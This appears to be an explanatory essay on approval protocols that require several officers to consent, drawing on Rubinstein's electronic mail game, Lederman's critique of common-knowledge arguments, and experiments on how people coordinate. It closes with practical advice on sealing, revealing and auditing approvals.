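A supplier who quotes a risk of one in a million should be able to state the assumptions about message loss behind that figure: the loss rate, whether losses are independent, how often shared outages occur, and whether anyone could block messages deliberately. The loss rate should reflect the conditions in which operators will use the system, such as storms, rather than a yearly average.

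Testing can rarely confirm a very small risk directly. If $N$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about $3/N$ at the usual 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.001 therefore takes around 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes 3 million. Most claims of such small risks instead rest on multiplying larger probabilities, which is valid only if the losses are independent.

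That assumption is easier to test. An auditor can ask for logs showing how often the channel lost all three copies of an order. If each copy has an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, this should happen about once in 1,000 orders. If it happens twenty times in 1,000, the losses are clustered and the calculation for six copies is invalid.

The auditor also needs an estimate of the damage from each station acting alone, because the two amounts may differ and the protocol determines which station can end up acting alone. Multiplying each estimate by the probability of that failure and by the number of operations a year gives an expected yearly cost, which the owner can compare with the price of rebuilding the system around a single executor. The officers should also see the remaining risk, because they accept it when they approve the operation.

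## Approvers whose consent depends on the others' consent

With a single executor, the specification lets each officer sign without knowing what the others will do. But suppose the policy requires both Ada and Ben to sign. Ada may think an outage is justified and still not sign unless she expects Ben to, because a lone signature achieves nothing and leaves her on record as the only person who backed the request. If Ben feels the same way, a justified request can fail even though neither objects to it.

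The best-known argument that such officers need common knowledge is the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989.

### The electronic mail game

Suppose a requested outage is justified with probability one half, and only Ada can see whether it is. If it is, her console automatically sends a message to Ben's. Each console then automatically answers every message it receives, until a message is lost. The channel loses each message with probability 0.1. Each officer sees how many messages their own console has sent and then decides whether to sign.

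The payoffs below come from a later version of the game.

| | Both sign | Only one signs | Neither signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage justified | 1 each | −2 for the signer, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| Outage not justified | −2 each | −2 for the signer, 0 for the other | 0 each |

The threshold $D/(1+D)$ from the grid applies here with $D = 2$. If Ada knows the outage is justified, she should sign when she thinks Ben is at least two-thirds likely to sign.

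Suppose her console has sent one message and received no answer. Either the channel lost her message, with probability 0.1, or it delivered her message and lost Ben's reply, with probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The probability that it lost her message is therefore

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.09} = \frac{1}{2-0.1} = \frac{10}{19} \approx 0.53$$

The same calculation applies to any later message that goes unanswered, whoever sent it.

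The next table shows how this affects the officers' decisions. The last column assumes that the other officer signs unless the earlier rows rule it out.

| Officer | Messages sent | Most likely situation | Most that signing can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | The outage is not justified (certain) | −2 |
| Ben | 0 | The outage is not justified (10/11) | −19/11 ≈ −1.73 |
| Ada | 1 | Ben has sent 0 and won't sign (10/19) | −11/19 ≈ −0.58 |
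| Ben | 1 | Ada has sent 1 and won't sign (10/19) | −11/19 |
| Ada | 2 | Ben has sent 1 and won't sign (10/19) | −11/19 |

Each row relies on the one before it, and the pattern continues forever. After a hundred messages each, both officers know that the outage is justified, and they have mutual knowledge of this to a very high level, but neither signs. A more reliable channel doesn't help, because with loss probability $\varepsilon$, signing is worth at most $-(1+\varepsilon)/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is about −0.5 even when the channel loses only one message in a million.

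Gonczarowski and Moses note that their looser definition of common knowledge doesn't help the officers either, because the game lacks common knowledge in practice as well as formally.

But this result depends on the number of messages and the penalty for signing alone. Suppose Ada's console sends one message and Ben's is not set up to reply. Ada then assigns probability 0.9 to Ben having received it. If she expects him to sign when he has, her expected payoff from signing is $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Fewer messages make agreement easier because Ada no longer has to worry about a missing reply. If replies were kept but the penalty were 0.5 instead of 2, an Ada who expected Ben to sign on receiving her message would have an expected payoff of $(9 - 5)/19 \approx 0.21$ from signing without a reply. More generally, she can sign without a reply if the penalty is below $1-\varepsilon$. Mutual refusal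 is still possible in both cases, because an officer who expects the other to refuse should refuse too.

So each officer only needs to be confident enough that the other will sign, and common *p*-belief can make them so without common knowledge. The endless acknowledgements prevent that confidence, at least if both officers reason as the table assumes.

### Lederman's reply

Harvey Lederman, who devised the sailboat puzzle, rejects that assumption. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, starts from three claims about the two generals that can't all be true:

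1. Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that they will.
2. The messages can't give them this common belief.
3. It can be rational to attack after a finite number of messages.

Common belief is defined like common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows". Lederman keeps the third claim because it would be bizarre to explain to the Queen that "with only seventeen messages, we just weren't ready to attack".

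Another option is to drop the second claim and say that the generals do reach common belief after five or six messages. Lederman thinks this may be true of people who haven't thought it through, but it doesn't apply to a general who has. On receiving his fourth message, the northern general can work out exactly which levels of knowledge are missing. He can still reason that the southern general has received three messages, that any sensible person would attack after three, and that he himself should therefore attack too.

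The proof of the first claim is close to that of Proposition 4, but it assumes rationality instead of a correct protocol. Suppose each general attacks only if he believes the other will, and believes that he is attacking when he is. If both attack, each then believes that both are attacking. If each also believes that the other is rational in this sense, each believes that the other believes that both are attacking. The proof needs another level of belief in rationality for each further level of belief in the attack, so it needs common belief in rationality to establish common belief in the attack. Lederman shows that no finite level of belief in rationality is enough for the proof.

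For example, suppose the generals have never met, and each thinks the other might be a fanatic who attacks regardless. They exchange notes saying "I will attack only if I believe that you will". Each may now believe that the other is rational and that the other believes the same of him, without such beliefs continuing through every level. Lederman gives a model in which such generals rationally attack.

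The same idea works in the mail game. Lederman's model has two types of each player, which translate to the officers as follows.

| Type | Signs once their console has sent | Belief about the other officer |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty Ada | 1 message | Ben is certainly bold |
| Careful Ada | 2 messages | Ben is bold (0.6) or careful (0.4) |
| Bold Ben | 1 message | Ada is hasty (0.6) or careful (0.4) |
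| Careful Ben | 2 messages | Ada is certainly careful |

Only hasty Ada is irrational. She signs after one unanswered message, although she knows that Ben won't sign if he didn't get it, so she expects to lose 11/19. Now consider bold Ben after his console has sent one message. A hasty Ada will sign whether or not his reply arrived. A careful Ada will sign only if it did, which makes signing worth −11/19 against her. On average, signing is worth

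$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times \left(-\tfrac{11}{19}\right) = \tfrac{7}{19} \approx 0.37$$

So bold Ben is right to sign. A careful Ada who has sent two messages also expects 7/19, because Ben may be bold. A careful Ben can then safely sign after two messages as well. If both officers are in fact careful, each is certain that the other is rational, and they still sign. For them to sign, it is enough that Ada thinks Ben might think she is hasty. Lederman adds that larger models of this kind allow any finite level of certainty about rationality.

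Lederman defends including an irrational type by arguing that decision theory does not require people to be certain that others are rational, any more than it requires them to be certain of the laws of physics. This seems right for human officers, who have no way to establish common belief in each other's rationality and little reason to act as if they had it.

It is less convincing for software. Suppose a designer installs the same program at both consoles. The program signs only when signing maximises its expected payoff, and the designer builds this fact into each copy's knowledge from the start. Common belief in rationality is then part of the design, and Rubinstein's argument applies in full. The designer can avoid this by giving both copies a fixed rule, such as signing once they have sent two messages. Such a rule works well overall, even though following it is not always the best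 choice for one copy at the last moment.

Lederman (2017) also proposes in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people know what others will do mostly from experience. People tend to do their part when an outcome is obviously best for everyone, just as pedestrians tend not to walk into each other. If Ben has nearly always signed justified requests once he heard about them, Ada can sign as soon as she gets a reply, without working through any levels of knowledge. This is only one possible theory, and Lederman says choosing between it and others would take a lot of empirical work.

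### What the reply leaves in place

None of this helps the two stations in version two of the grid. Lederman's generals attack when attacking is a good bet, and the model includes a situation in which the northern general attacks alone. He can't distinguish it from one in which both attack, so he attacks in both. A specification that forbids acting alone rules out any protocol that allows this.

Lederman acknowledges that Halpern and Moses make the stronger assumption that neither general ever attacks without the other, and accepts that it may suit their setting. It would be strange to assume this about the generals in the paradox, because a general who knew that his colleague would always match him would have nothing to worry about. The reply therefore limits the conclusions we can draw from the theorem about people who make their own choices, but not about protocols.

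### What people do

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues tested whether people respond to these differences in knowledge. Their paper, *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), reports four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In each pair, one person played a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs with the other, which paid more but only if both tried.

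The researchers varied what each player knew about the higher profit. A player with private knowledge knew about it but didn't know whether the partner did. At the first of two levels of shared knowledge, the player also knew that the partner knew. At the second, the player also knew that the partner knew that the player knew. In the common knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the profit to both players.

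| | Private | Shared | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), quoting Thomas | About 15% | About 50% | 85% |
| Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* | About 10% | Just under half | About 90% |

Both sets of figures are rounded, but they show the same pattern. The large jump between shared and common knowledge shows that the way people learn something affects whether they take a risk on it, but not that they reason through infinitely many levels. Lederman points out that people may simply be responding to an informal sense that something is public, which a loudspeaker creates and a private message doesn't. The private messages in such studies are also harder to follow. *Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) gives this as one explanation for why several levels of "she knows that he knows" don't feel like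 a public announcement, because the listener may doubt that the other person understood the sentence.

Lederman cites work by Camerer (2003), Kneeland (2016) and others in which people playing close relatives of the mail game for the first time tend to choose the risky option with comparatively high probability after only a few messages, contrary to Rubinstein's prediction. However, first-time play is a poor guide to the behavior of officers who approve requests every week and may have learned from approving when others did not. Lederman notes that models in which people reason only a few steps ahead fit such results better than models with common knowledge of rationality. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, also use differences in how players think to explain why they fail to coordinate without common knowledge.

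People can also be too confident that something is common knowledge. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) ran three experiments with 802 people, using a two-person game in which the best outcome required a certain fact to be common knowledge. The fact could never become common knowledge, but the players had to work this out themselves. Even with only a few levels of shared knowledge, most acted as if they had common knowledge, said they were about as certain as if they did, and incurred significant penalties when their partner chose differently. Either they couldn't tell shared knowledge from common knowledge, or they assumed that their partner couldn't.

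This is consistent with the butcher and baker results, because Thomas and colleagues told their players exactly who knew what. People seem to respond to the distinction when it is pointed out but miss it when they have to deduce it. Two operators who each control a breaker by hand may therefore go ahead after a couple of acknowledgements, certain that it is safe. With a single executor, the same overconfidence does much less harm, since at worst one approver signs and the others don't.

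In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) studied what people think *others* know. They showed 57 people animations of two security guards who both see a student spill coffee, then asked whether one guard would be justified in a belief with 18 nested levels of "she knows that I know". When the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5 percent said yes. When each had seen the spill from a hidden position, 17.5 percent still did. The second figure should have been zero, and so should the ratings for several simpler beliefs that participants often accepted. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, crediting a character with one more level of belief than the story allowed, until the third noticed.

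Small details of presentation can affect whether people know what others have been told. *Best practices in replication* describes a repeat of a laboratory game in which each participant's reward depends on the group's lowest effort. In the original, the experimenters displayed the instructions and also read them aloud. In the repeat, participants only read them on their own screens, so they could not tell whether everyone had received the same ones. Approval requests usually arrive on individual screens too. To let the officers know that they all have the same request, it may be better to read it out on a shared call, or at least to show each officer who else has opened it.

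All these participants were human, so the results may not apply to language models acting as approvers. A model that imitates ordinary people might sign after one or two messages, while one that recognises Rubinstein's game might refuse, as the textbook answer prescribes. A designer can test this by giving the models the officers' payoffs and varying the number of messages, the penalty for signing alone and the description of the other approver.

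### When company makes approvers careless

Seeing that Ada has signed removes Ben's fear of standing alone. But it may also make him check less carefully.

Part of this effect is reasonable. Suppose 5 percent of requests are harmful, and Ada refuses 90 percent of those and approves all the others. Her approval then lowers the probability that a request is harmful from 5 percent to $0.005/0.955$, or about 0.5 percent. If checking takes Ben an hour, he may well decide that other work is a better use of his time. But the organisation added a second officer to catch the harmful requests that Ada misses. And if an attacker has stolen Ada's key, her signature is no evidence that a request is safe.

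Hiding Ada's signature doesn't fully solve the problem, because Ada and Ben each still know that somebody else is checking. In EP-QUORUM, Schrock warns that adding people can make things worse by spreading responsibility across a group "in which no member feels decisive". Whether it does depends on how far their attention falls. One careful officer might catch 90 percent of harmful requests and miss 10 percent. Two officers who each catch a fraction $c$, independently, miss $(1-c)^2$. If sharing the job lowers $c$ to 0.8, they miss 4 percent, which is still an improvement. If it lowers $c$ to 0.6, they miss 16 percent, which is worse than one officer who felt responsible. Two officers do as well as one at $c \approx 0.68$.

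Schrock also advises showing earlier decisions to later signers, to guard against a dishonest collecting service that gives each officer a different description. This seems to contradict the warning, but the aim is to make each approval an informed response to the previous ones. Ben therefore needs to see the description Ada saw and her reasons. If his screen showed only "Ada approved", he would have little to compare, and the message could still make him less careful. Schrock doesn't cite experiments for either the warning or the advice.

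An organisation can gather its own evidence by monitoring how long people in each role take to sign and how often they refuse. Schrock, who suggests this, treats an approval given within moments of opening the request as a sign of rubber-stamping. The collecting service supplies these times, so an auditor shouldn't rely on them heavily unless the operator has signed the record, and even a signed record can be false. Taking a long time to sign also doesn't prove that the approver read the request.

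A better test is to send officers realistic but harmless copies of bad requests, choosing at random whether each officer sees a colleague's approval. If officers catch 90 percent of these when approvals are hidden and 70 percent when they are visible, about 60 test requests per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The executor must be unable to carry out the test requests, whatever the officers decide.

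### When to show other approvals

If the officers are there to catch one another's mistakes, or to guard against a stolen key, each should decide before seeing what the others decided. This requires threshold approval, because under ordered approval the shift manager can infer from being asked to sign that the engineer has approved. EP-QUORUM's threshold mode gives each officer a separate signing procedure, so it allows a designer to hide the earlier results.

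If a later approver's job is to review an earlier one's work, hiding that work from them makes no sense. A safety inspector who has to judge an engineer's isolation plan needs to see the plan, the engineer's reasons for it and any doubts the engineer has. The organisation should count the inspector as a reviewer of the engineer's work, and shouldn't multiply the two people's miss rates as if they had checked independently.

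If officers are afraid of being the only one to approve, the collecting service can keep every decision sealed until all the officers have answered or the approval window closes. It then reveals the approvals only if there are enough of them. Colleagues don't see that an officer approved alone, which lowers the penalty in the mail game, and nobody can copy an earlier answer. Auditors should still see the full record so that they can spot an officer who approves everything.

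A refusal may reflect something the other approvers don't know. Under a 2-of-3 rule, Ada might refuse because she has noticed the repair crew still in the yard, while the other two approve without having seen it. EP-QUORUM records a refusal as a signed decision that can't later turn into an approval, and lets the organisation weigh it as evidence against the request. For dangerous actions, it would be safer to pause the request as soon as anyone refuses and show everyone the reason, since a mistaken objection usually causes only a delay.
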